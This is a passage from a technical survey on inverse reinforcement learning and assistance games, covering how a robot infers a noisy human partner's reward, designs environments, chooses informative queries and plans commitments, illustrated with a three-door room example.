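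Suppose a person must move to an adjacent square at every step on a grid coloured like a chessboard. Each move takes them to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from that of every black one would therefore leave the person's behaviour unchanged. If the robot locks one door, so that a person who tries it stays where they are, that square becomes linked to its neighbours of the other colour and through them to the whole grid, which makes the reward identifiable.

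These results assume exact probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that with real data, the two environments must also differ enough that small errors in the probabilities do not become large errors in the reward. For example, suppose the robot never opens C, but can arrange for door A to lead to C one time in a hundred. The value of C then affects the person's choices a hundred times less than if C were open. To estimate C's value equally well, the robot would need about ten thousand times as many walks.

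### How much noise is best

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study the same question in one-shot games. A leader with m possible actions commits to a strategy, and a follower responds according to the Boltzmann formula with a known inverse temperature. The follower's payoffs are unknown and need not match the leader's. If the leader sees the follower's exact choice probabilities, any m linearly independent commitments are enough to recover every payoff difference that affects the follower's behaviour, however many actions the follower has. This is because each commitment gives the payoff differences averaged over the leader's actions.

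In the three-door room, even fewer are enough, because a door's value doesn't depend on which other door is open. Opening A and B gives the difference in value between A and B, and opening A and C gives the difference between A and C.

If the leader sees only single choices, the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to m/ρ, where ρ is the smallest positive probability that the follower assigns to any action. Earlier algorithms for perfectly rational followers can need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

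The leader can also lose a great deal by not knowing how the follower errs. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other, whatever the leader does, so a rational follower never takes the first. The leader would then earn 0.9 from its action A and 1.1 from its action B. But if the follower takes the worse action, the leader gets 100 from A and −99 from B. At an inverse temperature of 7.6, which they cite from experiments with people, the follower takes the worse action 32 per cent of the time, so the leader's expected payoff is about 32 from A and −31 from B.

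Noise helps only up to a point. Suppose two doors differ in value by 1 and the robot knows β. The table gives the approximate number of walks the robot needs to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| β | Probability of the better door | Walks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 240 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

At low β, the person's choices depend only weakly on the values, and at high β, the person makes so few mistakes that their frequency is hard to measure. Wu and colleagues saw similar effects at both extremes in simulated games. For highly rational followers, they replace any commitment that nearly always gets the same response with a random mixture, which can bring the follower's options closer in value. By the approximation used in the table, measuring a gap close to zero at β = 10 takes about four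 walks instead of 22,000.

In the earlier work, all the followers were simulated, and the leader could commit to any of its actions. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) poses a similar problem with continuous actions, in which a leader tries to infer the costs that a noisy follower aims to minimise.

### Designing environments step by step

With the complete control that Theorem 2 assumes, the learner can find the reward without guessing it first. Amin and Singh gave a method in 2016 for an optimal partner whose complete policy is visible. The learner begins by pairing up states. In each state of a pair, the partner can stay forever or move to the other state, and its choice shows which state is at least as good as the other. The learner can test all the pairs in one environment, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure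 finds the worst state.

In each remaining state, the learner then offers the partner a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The learner raises α for that state if the partner gambles and lowers it if the partner stays. Each environment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward. For 392 states, the learner would need nine environments to find the best state, nine to find the worst, and seven more to place every other reward within an interval of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

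Ties do no harm here, because the learner infers a true inequality whichever of two equally good options the partner chooses. The estimate is approximate, as it must be if the learner does not rely on ties. A noisy partner would sometimes choose the worse option when the two were close in value, so the learner would have to repeat the question or use Bayes' rule instead of discarding half the range.

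If the learner can choose only from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule. It picks the environment whose response is guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the remaining reward functions, measured by volume or by a prior. Because eliminating reward functions has diminishing returns, they can show that the greedy rule nearly matches the best possible strategy if it may use more environments by a logarithmic factor. Finding the greedy choice exactly is usually impractical, so their program compares random samples of environments and reward functions.

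They tested the approach on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred rewards averaged more than 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the margin method. Many reward functions fit the behaviour in a single maze, which made it hard for the margin method to find the true one.

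*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed combining several tasks with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and the learner share an environment. The interactive setting of 2022 comes close to this. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis later returned to a learner that designs the environment directly. Their rule picks the environment where the current estimate is likely to perform worst, which tests the learner's policy against reward functions that would make it fail. Amin and Singh's rule instead gives equal priority to eliminating each remaining reward function.

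### Choosing queries by expected information

For noisy partners, a learner can choose the query that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues apply this idea to a learner that picks the state from which the partner starts a demonstration. Their first criterion, Reward-EIG (expected information gain), is the mutual information between the reward function and the demonstration:

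Reward-EIG = E[ln P(demonstration | r) − ln P(demonstration)],

where the average is over the posterior and the demonstrations it predicts. Their second criterion, PAC-EIG, measures information about the learner's own mistakes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It takes the policy that is most likely to be optimal in each state and compares its action with every alternative. The action can be no worse than the alternative, worse by less than a small threshold, or worse by at least that much. PAC-EIG is the expected information about which of the three is true for each comparison.

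The two criteria can lead to different choices of which doors to open. Suppose the person has walked through A once, with A and B open, so the probabilities of H1, H2 and H3 are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The robot may now open two doors for the person, and will later have to walk through one of the three itself. Door A is the robot's best choice under H1 and H2, but a mistake under H3.

| Doors opened next | Entropy of the person's choice | Reward-EIG | PAC-EIG |
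|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.452 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| A and C | 0.628 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| B and C | 0.645 | 0.126 | 0.042 |

All values are in nats. Reward-EIG favours B and C, because each hypothesis predicts a different choice between them. PAC-EIG favours A and B, because it does not count information that separates H1 from H2.

The entropy column measures how unpredictable the person's choice is. Kweon and colleagues (2023) used a similar criterion, the summed entropy of the partner's predicted actions along a demonstration. But unpredictable choices aren't always informative. Suppose the room had two more doors that the robot knew to be equally good. The person would choose between them at random, with an entropy of 0.693, the highest of any pair. A robot using this criterion would keep opening those two doors and never learn anything.

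Bajgar, Gould and colleagues built the same problem into a grid with a "jail" square that the partner can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the entropy criterion selected the jail for a demonstration every time. Their own two criteria both led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

An older criterion, by Lopes and colleagues (2009), uses the learner's uncertainty about the partner's action probabilities. A learner using it avoids the jail but can waste queries in another way. In an example from Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, one action in the first state is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other is worth 1. In the second state, each of two actions is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The learner already knows which action is best in the first state, but the entropy of the partner's action probabilities is higher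 there (0.69, compared with 0.60 in the second), so the learner queries the first state even though it has nothing useful left to learn there.

The bound on the expected number of demonstrations, described in the section on the prior, is based on PAC-EIG. As long as no policy is good enough with the required probability, there is a state where a demonstration will provide at least a minimum amount of information on average. The bound is the learner's initial uncertainty divided by this minimum. It is extremely loose, at about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, a permitted loss of 0.1 and a permitted failure probability of 0.1.

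The experiments needed far fewer queries. On random grids of 100 squares with two possible starting squares, PAC-EIG reached that standard within 50 single-action queries when it gave more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often. The unweighted version did about as well as Reward-EIG and a third criterion, from Brown and colleagues (2018), which looks for starting states where the learner's policy risks a large loss, so most of the gain came from the weighting. On grids of 64 squares where every square could be the start, both new criteria did better than the entropy methods but roughly matched Brown and colleagues' criterion.

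Either criterion could rank commitments in the interactive game if the learner used it to choose a policy instead of a starting state. But the learner would have to solve a new set of planning problems for each commitment it considered, so in the maze it could apply the criterion only to a short list of policies.

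## Choosing a policy under uncertainty with a suboptimal partner

A learner that knows the reward function must still choose a policy to commit to. If the partner is optimal, the learner can calculate the best pair of policies, one for each agent, and commit to its own policy from that pair. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that no other commitment does better. An optimal partner will respond at least as well as it would by following its policy from the pair, and no other pair can beat the best one. Finding the best pair is an ordinary planning problem in which one decision-maker chooses both agents' actions.

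A robot that commits to its part of the best joint policy can do poorly with a noisy partner, because that policy makes no allowance for mistakes. Suppose the robot can open either an uneven pair of doors, worth 1 and 0, or an even pair, worth 0.9 each. The best joint policy is for the robot to open the uneven pair and the person to walk through the door worth 1. But a person with β = 2 chooses that door only 88 per cent of the time, so the uneven pair yields 0.88 on average, less than the 0.9 from the even pair. The uneven pair is better only if the person chooses correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, which requires a β above about 2.2.

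### No commitment is best in every state

With several decisions in a row, the learner's later actions also affect what the partner does now. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove their Theorem 3 with a small example. The partner starts at a fork. One path leads directly to a reward, and the other leads to a branch where the learner grants either a smaller reward or nothing. Let the direct reward be 2, the smaller reward 1 and β = 1, with no discounting.

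| Commitment | Probability of the direct path | Value at the fork | Value in the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | e²/(e² + e) = 0.731 | 0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × 1 = 1.73 | 1 |
| Grant 0 | e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 | 0.881 × 2 = 1.76 | 0 |

Granting nothing makes entering the branch a worse mistake, so the partner makes it 12 per cent of the time instead of 27. At the fork, the benefit of fewer mistakes slightly outweighs the lost reward. Once the partner is in the branch, however, granting a reward of 1 is clearly better. The problem therefore has no dominating commitment, meaning one that is best in every state. The theorem covers any partner who chooses each action with probability proportional to a strictly increasing function of its value. For any smaller reward, granting nothing is better at the fork if the direct reward is large enough.

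The advantage of closing the branch depends on β. At β = 2, granting 0 yields 1.96 from the fork and granting 1 yields 1.88. At β = 0.5, the partner enters the branch so often that granting 1 is better, yielding 1.62 compared with 1.46 for granting 0. The two commitments are equally good at β = 0.88. At very high β, the partner almost never enters the branch, so what the learner does there makes little difference.

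Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the last decisions, which is valid when the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agents got there. In the example, a learner using it would grant 1 in the branch and obtain only 1.73 from the fork. The best commitment depends on where episodes start, so Kleine Büning and colleagues define regret for a given distribution of starting states. Here, granting 1 is better overall if more than about 3 per cent of episodes start in the branch. The commitment must also be binding. A learner free to reconsider would grant 1 once the partner had entered the branch, and a partner who expected this would behave as if the learner had promised 1 from the start.

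An ε-greedy partner, who takes the best action except for occasional random choices, can also leave the learner without a dominating commitment (Lemma 3). Suppose ε = 0.2, so that a partner with two actions takes the wrong one a tenth of the time. At the fork, the partner chooses between a direct path worth 1 and a branch where the learner either grants nothing or lets the partner choose between rewards of 2 and −17. Once in the branch, letting the partner choose is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 17 = 0.1, slightly better than the 0 from granting nothing. But the partner plans at the fork as if it will make no further mistakes, so it values the branch at 2 and usually enters it, for an expected total of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If the learner instead commits to granting nothing, the partner usually takes the direct path, and the expected total is 0.9.

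### Planning with two value functions

For Boltzmann partners, Kleine Büning and colleagues offer an approximate method, Algorithm 2, which keeps two values for each state. V is the actual value, given the partner's mistakes, and V̂ is the value the partner expects if it acts optimally from then on. The algorithm goes through the states repeatedly until V settles:

1. For every pair of actions, calculate Q̂(s, a, b) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V̂(s′).
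2. Put Q̂ into the Boltzmann formula to predict how the partner would respond to each learner action.
3. Choose the learner action with the highest value according to V, averaged over the predicted responses.
4. Update V using the predicted responses, and V̂ using the partner's best action.

Algorithm 3 follows the same idea for ε-greedy partners.

Algorithm 2 correctly opens the even pair of doors because it accounts for the person's mistakes when it compares the robot's actions. But Algorithms 2 and 3 both choose the robot's action in each state separately, as though a dominating commitment existed. In the examples with a fork, Algorithm 2 would grant 1 and obtain 1.73 instead of 1.76, while Algorithm 3 would allow the risky choice and obtain 0.19 instead of 0.9. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the method can converge to a suboptimal policy.

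They compared both algorithms with a learner that played its half of the best joint policy, using their maze and random problems with the reward known. Algorithm 2 did better throughout, with the largest advantage at low β and almost none at β = 20. Algorithm 3 also did better, except at ε = 0, where both learners play optimally. Allowing for mistakes is therefore worthwhile, but the comparison does not show how far either algorithm falls short of the best commitment.

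### Partners with false beliefs or changing policies

An earlier paper, *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017), studied a partner who plans perfectly but has a wrong model of the world. An AI that knows the correct transition probabilities commits to a policy, and a human who believes in different probabilities responds optimally given those beliefs. Both know the reward.

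This problem can also lack a dominating policy, because the human's present action depends on everything the AI will do later. The current state alone is therefore not enough for planning. Adding the AI's remaining commitments to the state would solve this, but there are far too many of them. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof assumes that the two agents have different models, so it does not establish how hard the problem is when the partner is merely noisy.

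Their approximate algorithm works backwards from the final step. For each human action, it looks for the best mixture of AI actions that would make the human prefer that action, and keeps the best result. They tested it in simulated tasks where the human could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so. In one task, a driver overestimated the risk of accidents, by a factor of 25 in some tests, and so preferred slower lanes than was optimal.

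An AI that accounted for the human's false beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed the human's beliefs were correct. When overriding the AI carried only a small penalty, the AI that assumed correct beliefs did worse than the human would have done with full control, because the human kept overriding it and incurred the penalty each time.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues also show that an AI that ignores the human's false beliefs loses at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest total difference between the two models' predictions for any state and pair of actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, as in the experiments, no policy can have a total discounted reward above 20, so the bound is uninformative once d exceeds 0.025.

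Results differ on how accurate the learner's model of its partner needs to be. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that an AI could help even when its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes experiments in which a robot assists a person who is still learning which options are best. Robots that allowed for learning generally did better than robots that assumed a nearly optimal partner, even when the robots that allowed for learning had the wrong model of how the person learned. But some wrong models left the robot unable to help, and a robot designed for one learning rule reduced performance with every kind of person.

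Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, make no assumption about why the partner errs. Their learner knows the reward, but must choose its own policy before each episode and sees the partner's only afterward. If the partner's policy changes by at most about T^(−α) between episodes, where T is the number of episodes, the learner's total regret grows no faster than T^(1 − 3α/7) for α up to 7/4. With α = 1, the average regret per episode shrinks at least as fast as T^(−3/7). If the changes need not shrink as T grows, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, unless a well-known problem in learning from noisy data is easier than researchers believe.

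This kind of regret measures how much worse the learner did than the best fixed policy would have done against the policies the partner actually played. It ignores how the partner might have responded if the learner had acted differently. Radanovic and colleagues therefore need a further condition, "smoothness", to show that low regret implies a good joint result. Roughly, the learner must have a policy that limits the damage from any bad partner policy. Even then, they guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best joint return.

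### Planning for the average reward

A learner that watches first and then acts alone, like the one in the work of Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, can maximise its expected return under an unknown reward by planning for the posterior mean reward. In the interactive game, planning for the posterior mean can fail even if the posterior is exact and the partner is optimal. We constructed an example to show why. Either door A or door C is worth 1, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. Door B is known to be worth 0.6. The robot must open two doors.

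| Doors opened | Best value under the mean reward | True expected value, optimal person | True expected value, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.881 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.669 |

The mean reward is 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so a robot that plans for the mean opens B. But the person knows whether A or C is the valuable door and will walk through it, so opening both always yields 1. Planning for the mean amounts to assuming that the person is as uncertain as the robot. For a single choice by an optimal partner, the robot should maximise the expected value of the best open door. The mean reward gives only the value of the door that is best on average, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

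In longer problems, the correct value of a commitment π¹ is

E[V(π¹, π²(π¹, r, β); r)],

where the average is over the posterior for r and β, and V(π¹, π²; r) is the expected discounted reward of the two policies under r. Planning for the mean reward ignores that the partner's response changes with r. A very noisy partner makes little use of its knowledge, and in the example the robot should indeed open B if β is below about 0.27.

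The robot would soon correct this mistake, because with A and B open, it can learn from the person's choices whether A is valuable. But suppose β is 2 and there is a fourth door, D, which the robot knows is worth 0.55. Under the mean reward, the best pair is now B and D, which yields 0.576. The robot already knows both values, so the person's choices do not change its posterior, and it will open B and D in every episode. It loses about 0.30 per episode compared with opening A and C. The Bayesian algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues plans for the mean reward, so it could get stuck in this way.

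Their algorithm also averages β separately from the reward, which makes the partner seem more reliable than it is, as an earlier example showed. We can calculate the size of this error when the posterior samples differ only in the trade-off between β and the scale of the reward, with the gaps multiplied by λ and β divided by it. Averaging then multiplies the product of β and the gap, which determines the predicted choices, by

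E[λ] × E[1/λ] ≥ 1.

The inequality holds because 1/λ is convex, and the two sides are equal only if λ is the same in every sample. In the earlier example, λ was 1 in one sample and 0.4 in the other, so the factor was 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.225. The factor is 1.41 if λ is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 1, and 2.35 if it is uniformly distributed between 0.01 and 1.

This can change the learner's decision. When choosing between the uneven and even pairs of doors, a robot with the true β of 2 should open the even pair. With a factor of 1.225, the robot expects the person to choose correctly from the uneven pair 92 per cent of the time instead of 88, so it opens that pair. Converting all the samples to the same units before averaging would remove this error, but not the error from planning for the mean reward.

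### Exploration and immediate value

A learner that averages the value of each commitment over the full posterior avoids both errors, but if it considers only the next episode, it may never learn what it needs to know. Suppose doors A and B are worth 1 and 0.9, and the person's β is 2. Door C is worth 1.5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Opening A and B has an expected value of 0.955. Opening A and C yields 1.366 on average if C is valuable and 0.881 if it isn't, for an overall expected value of 0.929, so a learner that considers only the next episode keeps C closed.

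A greedy learner, which maximises the expected value of the next episode, therefore opens A and B. The person's choice reveals nothing about C, so the learner opens A and B again in every later episode. If C is in fact worth 1.5, the learner loses 0.41 in every episode.

Full Bayesian planning also accounts for how the learner could use what it learns. Opening A and C in the first episode gives an expected value 0.026 lower than opening A and B. However, there is an 18 per cent chance that the person walks through C. This would raise the probability that C is valuable from 0.1 to 0.41 and make A and C the better pair in the next episode. With three episodes left, opening A and C first gives an expected total of 2.883, compared with 2.865 for always opening A and B. With two left, the totals are 1.906 and 1.910, so always opening A and B is better.

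Posterior sampling is a way to explore with less computation. Before each episode, the learner draws one pair of r and β from the posterior and plays the best commitment for that pair. At first, it would open C in a tenth of episodes, so it would eventually try C, taking ten episodes on average. Because it draws r and β together, it also avoids the error from averaging them separately.

However, posterior sampling treats each draw as certain, so it never hedges. In the example where A or C is worth 1 and B is worth 0.6, suppose the robot may open only one door. It would open A or C on every draw, which yields 0.5 on average, although B would yield 0.6. The person would have no choice to make and the robot would see no reward, so the robot would learn nothing and keep making the same mistake. In most applications of posterior sampling, the learner sees the reward of each action it tries and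 can correct such mistakes.

The learner can also be optimistic and choose the commitment that does best under the most favourable reward function that is still plausible. It would then open C immediately and keep opening it until it no longer thought it plausible that C was valuable.

| Method | First choice in the example with C worth 1.5 or nothing | Planning in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, using posterior means | A and B | One problem, for the mean reward and mean β |
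| Greedy, using the full posterior | A and B | Every candidate commitment against every posterior sample |
| Posterior sampling | A and C with probability 0.1, otherwise A and B | One problem, for one sample |
| Optimism | A and C | A joint search over commitments and plausible rewards |
| Full Bayesian planning | A and C, if at least three episodes remain | Every sequence of commitments and responses |

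Full Bayesian planning has the highest expected return if the prior and the model of the partner are correct, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of episodes. With 20 candidate commitments, far fewer than the maze has, and 50 possible responses to each, there are 1,000 combinations for one episode and a billion for three, each with its own posterior.

Kleine Büning and colleagues chose the greedy method with posterior means. Its regret still fell in their experiments, perhaps because changes in the estimates, partly from sampling error, varied the learner's policies enough.

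### Regret guarantees

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a convergence result for optimal partners, but no comparable result for their Bayesian algorithm. They leave regret bounds as an open question and expect them to depend on how much the learner can affect the transitions.

Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, prove regret bounds for an optimistic learner with a noisy partner. The partner sees the learner's policy and responds according to a maximum-entropy model. The learner estimates this response by maximum likelihood, keeps a set of plausible models, and commits to the policy with the highest value under any of them. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret goes to zero. The result covers partners who plan ahead and partners who consider only immediate rewards, but the paper gives a computationally efficient algorithm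 only for the second kind, in problems with a linear structure. The learner also has its own reward function and observes its rewards, so the guarantee does not extend to a learner that never sees a reward.

Even a learner that sees the shared reward can need a very long time to learn from an optimal partner. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise" in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023). In their example, a human driver always swerves to avoid an aggressive self-driving car, so the car never experiences the consequences of its driving.

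In their mathematical version, the learner chooses a vector a, the partner chooses a number b between 0 and 1, and the expected reward is

(1 − b) × (θ·a) + b × (1 − Δ),

where the vector θ is unknown to the learner. The partner can ignore the learner's choice by setting b = 1, which guarantees an expected reward of 1 − Δ. An optimal partner does this unless a is already very close to θ, so nearly everything the learner tries leads to the same response and the same expected reward. To reduce its average regret to ε, the learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds, where d is the number of dimensions. If the learner could choose b as well, its total regret would grow only in proportion to d√T, up to logarithmic factors. A partner who sometimes made mistakes could help here, because it would occasionally set b below 1 and let the learner see what its own choice was worth.

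Other tasks are much easier. If a robot drops goods somewhere and an expert then carries them to the right place, the robot can go to that place next time. Zhao and colleagues prove that regret in a problem of this kind grows like (log T)² if the learner sees the expert's action, but like √T if it doesn't.

The task becomes harder still if the partner's preferences change from one round to the next. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies a leader who faces a randomly chosen type of follower in each round. The followers respond optimally, but the leader does not know their payoffs or how common each type is. If the leader sees only their actions, its regret can reach the order of 2^(2L), where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For L = 32, this is about 10¹⁹. The hard cases resemble the curse of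 expertise, because only a tiny region of commitments leads to a useful response and all the others look the same to the leader.

If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues estimates how common each type is, learns how each common type responds to different commitments, and discards commitments that are clearly too poor. It then repeats these steps with a stricter standard. The followers' payoffs in this game need not match the leader's, but the result suggests that a robot serving several people could learn much faster if it knew which of them had just responded.

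## Partners who teach, adapt or cannot see the learner's policy

The posterior for the interactive game depends on four assumptions about the partner: that the partner sees the learner's policy before acting, has finished learning the task, does not try to influence the learner's beliefs, and wants what the learner wants. When one of these assumptions fails, the learner sometimes needs only a different likelihood. In other cases, what the partner's behaviour means depends on how the partner expects the learner to interpret it, and the problem becomes a game with several solutions.

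### Partners who see only the learner's actions

Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest, as a natural extension of their setting, a partner who sees the learner's actions but not its policy. This partner has to guess what the learner will do next. Let m_h be its belief about the learner's policy at step h, which it updates each time the learner acts. The probability of the partner's choices becomes

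Σ P(m₀) × Π [exp(βQ*(s_h, m_h, b_h)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s_h, m_h, b′))],

where the first sum runs over the beliefs the partner may have started with, and Q* is the value of an action given the reward and the current belief. The learner knows its own past actions, so it can calculate each m_h from m₀. Because the belief carries over from one episode to the next, the product has to cover all the episodes together.

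Suppose the person in the three-door room must choose between A and C before seeing whether either is open, and gets nothing from a locked door. The robot now opens both every day, but over the previous five days it opened A every time and C once. If the person started with a uniform prior over how often each door is open, they now expect A to be open with probability 6/7 and C with probability 2/7. With β = 2, they choose as follows.

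| Hypothesis | Probability of C if the person knows the policy | Probability of C if they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.119 | 0.153 |
| H2 | 0.500 | 0.242 |

One attempt at C multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by 1.6 instead of 4.2. A robot that wrongly assumed the person knew its policy could become confident in the wrong hypothesis. If H2 were true and the person's belief stayed the same, a hundred choices would typically make H1 look about 4,000 times as probable as H2. The error shrinks if the person finds out each day which doors were open. After 20 more days, they would think C had a 0.81 probability of being open.

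The learner is also less able to design the partner's environment, because a new policy changes the partner's behaviour only after the partner notices it. But Bayes' rule still works with the new likelihood, provided the partner treats the learner's policy as a fact to estimate.

Knowing the reward function is no longer enough if each side tries to predict the other's reasoning. Suppose both know that H2 is true, the robot can open only one door, and the person has to choose at the same moment. Choosing A is best for each if the other chooses A, and the same is true of C, so the reward function does not determine which door they will choose. A commitment by the robot removes this difficulty if the person can see it before choosing.

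### Partners who are still learning

When a partner is still learning the task, its responses are no longer independent given r, β and the learner's policies, so the likelihood has to include the earlier episodes:

P(D_t | r, β) ∝ Π P(τ_i | D_{i−1}, π¹_i, r, β).

Suppose the person doesn't yet know what the doors are worth. They start by estimating each at 0.5 and learn a door's value by walking through it. The robot opens A and C twice, and the person walks through C and then A. The first choice has a probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Under H1, the person finds that C is worthless and switches to A with probability 0.731. Under H2, they find that C is worth 1 and switch with probability 0.269. The two choices together therefore favour H1 over H2 by 2.7 to 1.

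The formula for a partner who already knows the values favours H2 by 2.4 to 1, because it treats the walk through C as an informed choice. It also does not account for the order of the walks, but if the person had walked through A first and then C, the evidence would have favoured neither hypothesis, since A is worth 1 under both.

Jacq and colleagues (2019) studied inference from a demonstrator who improves over time. A simple model shows why improvement can help the learner. Suppose the partner knows r but improves its plans gradually. In each episode it evaluates its current policy π²_i, and in the next it chooses action b with probability proportional to exp(βQ_i(s, b)). Here Q_i(s, b) is the value of taking b once and then following π²_i. If the environment is fixed and the learner sees both policies in full, then in each state

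(P_b − P_b′)(I − γP_i)⁻¹r = ln[π²_{i+1}(b | s) / π²_{i+1}(b′ | s)] / (βγ),

where P_i contains the transition probabilities under π²_i. These equations are linear in r. The learner does not have to find an optimal policy for each candidate reward function, because it has already observed the policy that the partner was evaluating. Each improvement adds another set of equations. With trajectories alone, the learner would have to sum over the policies the partner might have had, as it does over blocked camera frames.

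This approach depends on knowing how the partner learns. Modeling a partner who tries actions out of curiosity, or forgets earlier results, requires a different likelihood. But the problem is still one of inference as long as the partner is not also trying to influence the learner.

### Partners who teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person observes. They also share a prior over that function. At each step, both see the state and choose their actions, then see each other's actions. Neither announces a policy in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has an incentive to behave informatively because the robot becomes more helpful as it learns.

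The 2016 paper illustrates this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. At θ = 0.49, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items would be worth 0.02 less, but the robot's would be worth 4.1 more. In the equilibrium that the paper calculates, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554).

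The paper also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited other areas of high reward. An algorithm chose each teaching demonstration by balancing its reward against how closely its features matched those the robot would expect under the true reward. The robot lost less value after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones, and it learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise. The simulated teacher knew which inference method the robot used, which a real person might not know.

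### Several solutions to the same game

The paperclip game has other equilibria, including one in which the person reverses the signal. Suppose two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If the robot follows this convention, the person does best to follow it too, because the robot makes far more items than the person does.

| Person's convention | Robot's convention | Average total reward |
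|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 69.3 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 68.3 |
| Natural | Reversed | 24.8 |

The reversed convention is only slightly worse than the natural one, but if the person and the robot follow different conventions, they do much worse than if the robot ignored the person and always made 50 of each, which would give an average total of 51.5. The robot can still apply Bayes' rule, but the likelihood depends on both the convention and the reward function. People would probably expect the natural convention here, but many tasks have no obvious one.

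The 2016 paper defines its optimal policies as the best the person and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ, and leaves how they would reach such an agreement to later work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that in an efficient solution, the person might transmit the reward parameters to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The game would then be easy, but people would still need a way to communicate what they want.

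"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) finds an optimal pair of policies by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only what the robot and the person both see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible reward function. This turns the game into a partially observable problem for one decision-maker, in which the state consists of the world state and the reward function. The robot can then act optimally using only the current world state and its posterior over reward functions.

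The difficulty is the number of rules. With three hypotheses and two open doors, there are only 2³ = 8 rules, but in the maze of Kleine Büning and colleagues, with 110,544 possible reward placements and four moves, there are 4¹¹⁰⁵⁴⁴ for each state, a number with more than 66,000 digits. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the person has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor without losing optimality. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is rational. It let them solve larger problems, in which the person taught and the robot achieved a higher value by interpreting the behaviour as teaching.

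### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

Another approach fixes in advance how far each side reasons about the other. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who only pursues the reward, from a pedagogic one, who also tries to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching a literal robot. Stopping at this level gives one definite likelihood, although the reasoning could continue indefinitely.

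In their experiments, Milli and Dragan use a model from Ho and colleagues. The pedagogic person adds a bonus to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal robot's probability for the true reward function),

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. They then choose actions according to the Boltzmann formula for r′. The robot's posterior keeps its usual form, with Q-values for r′ in place of those for r.

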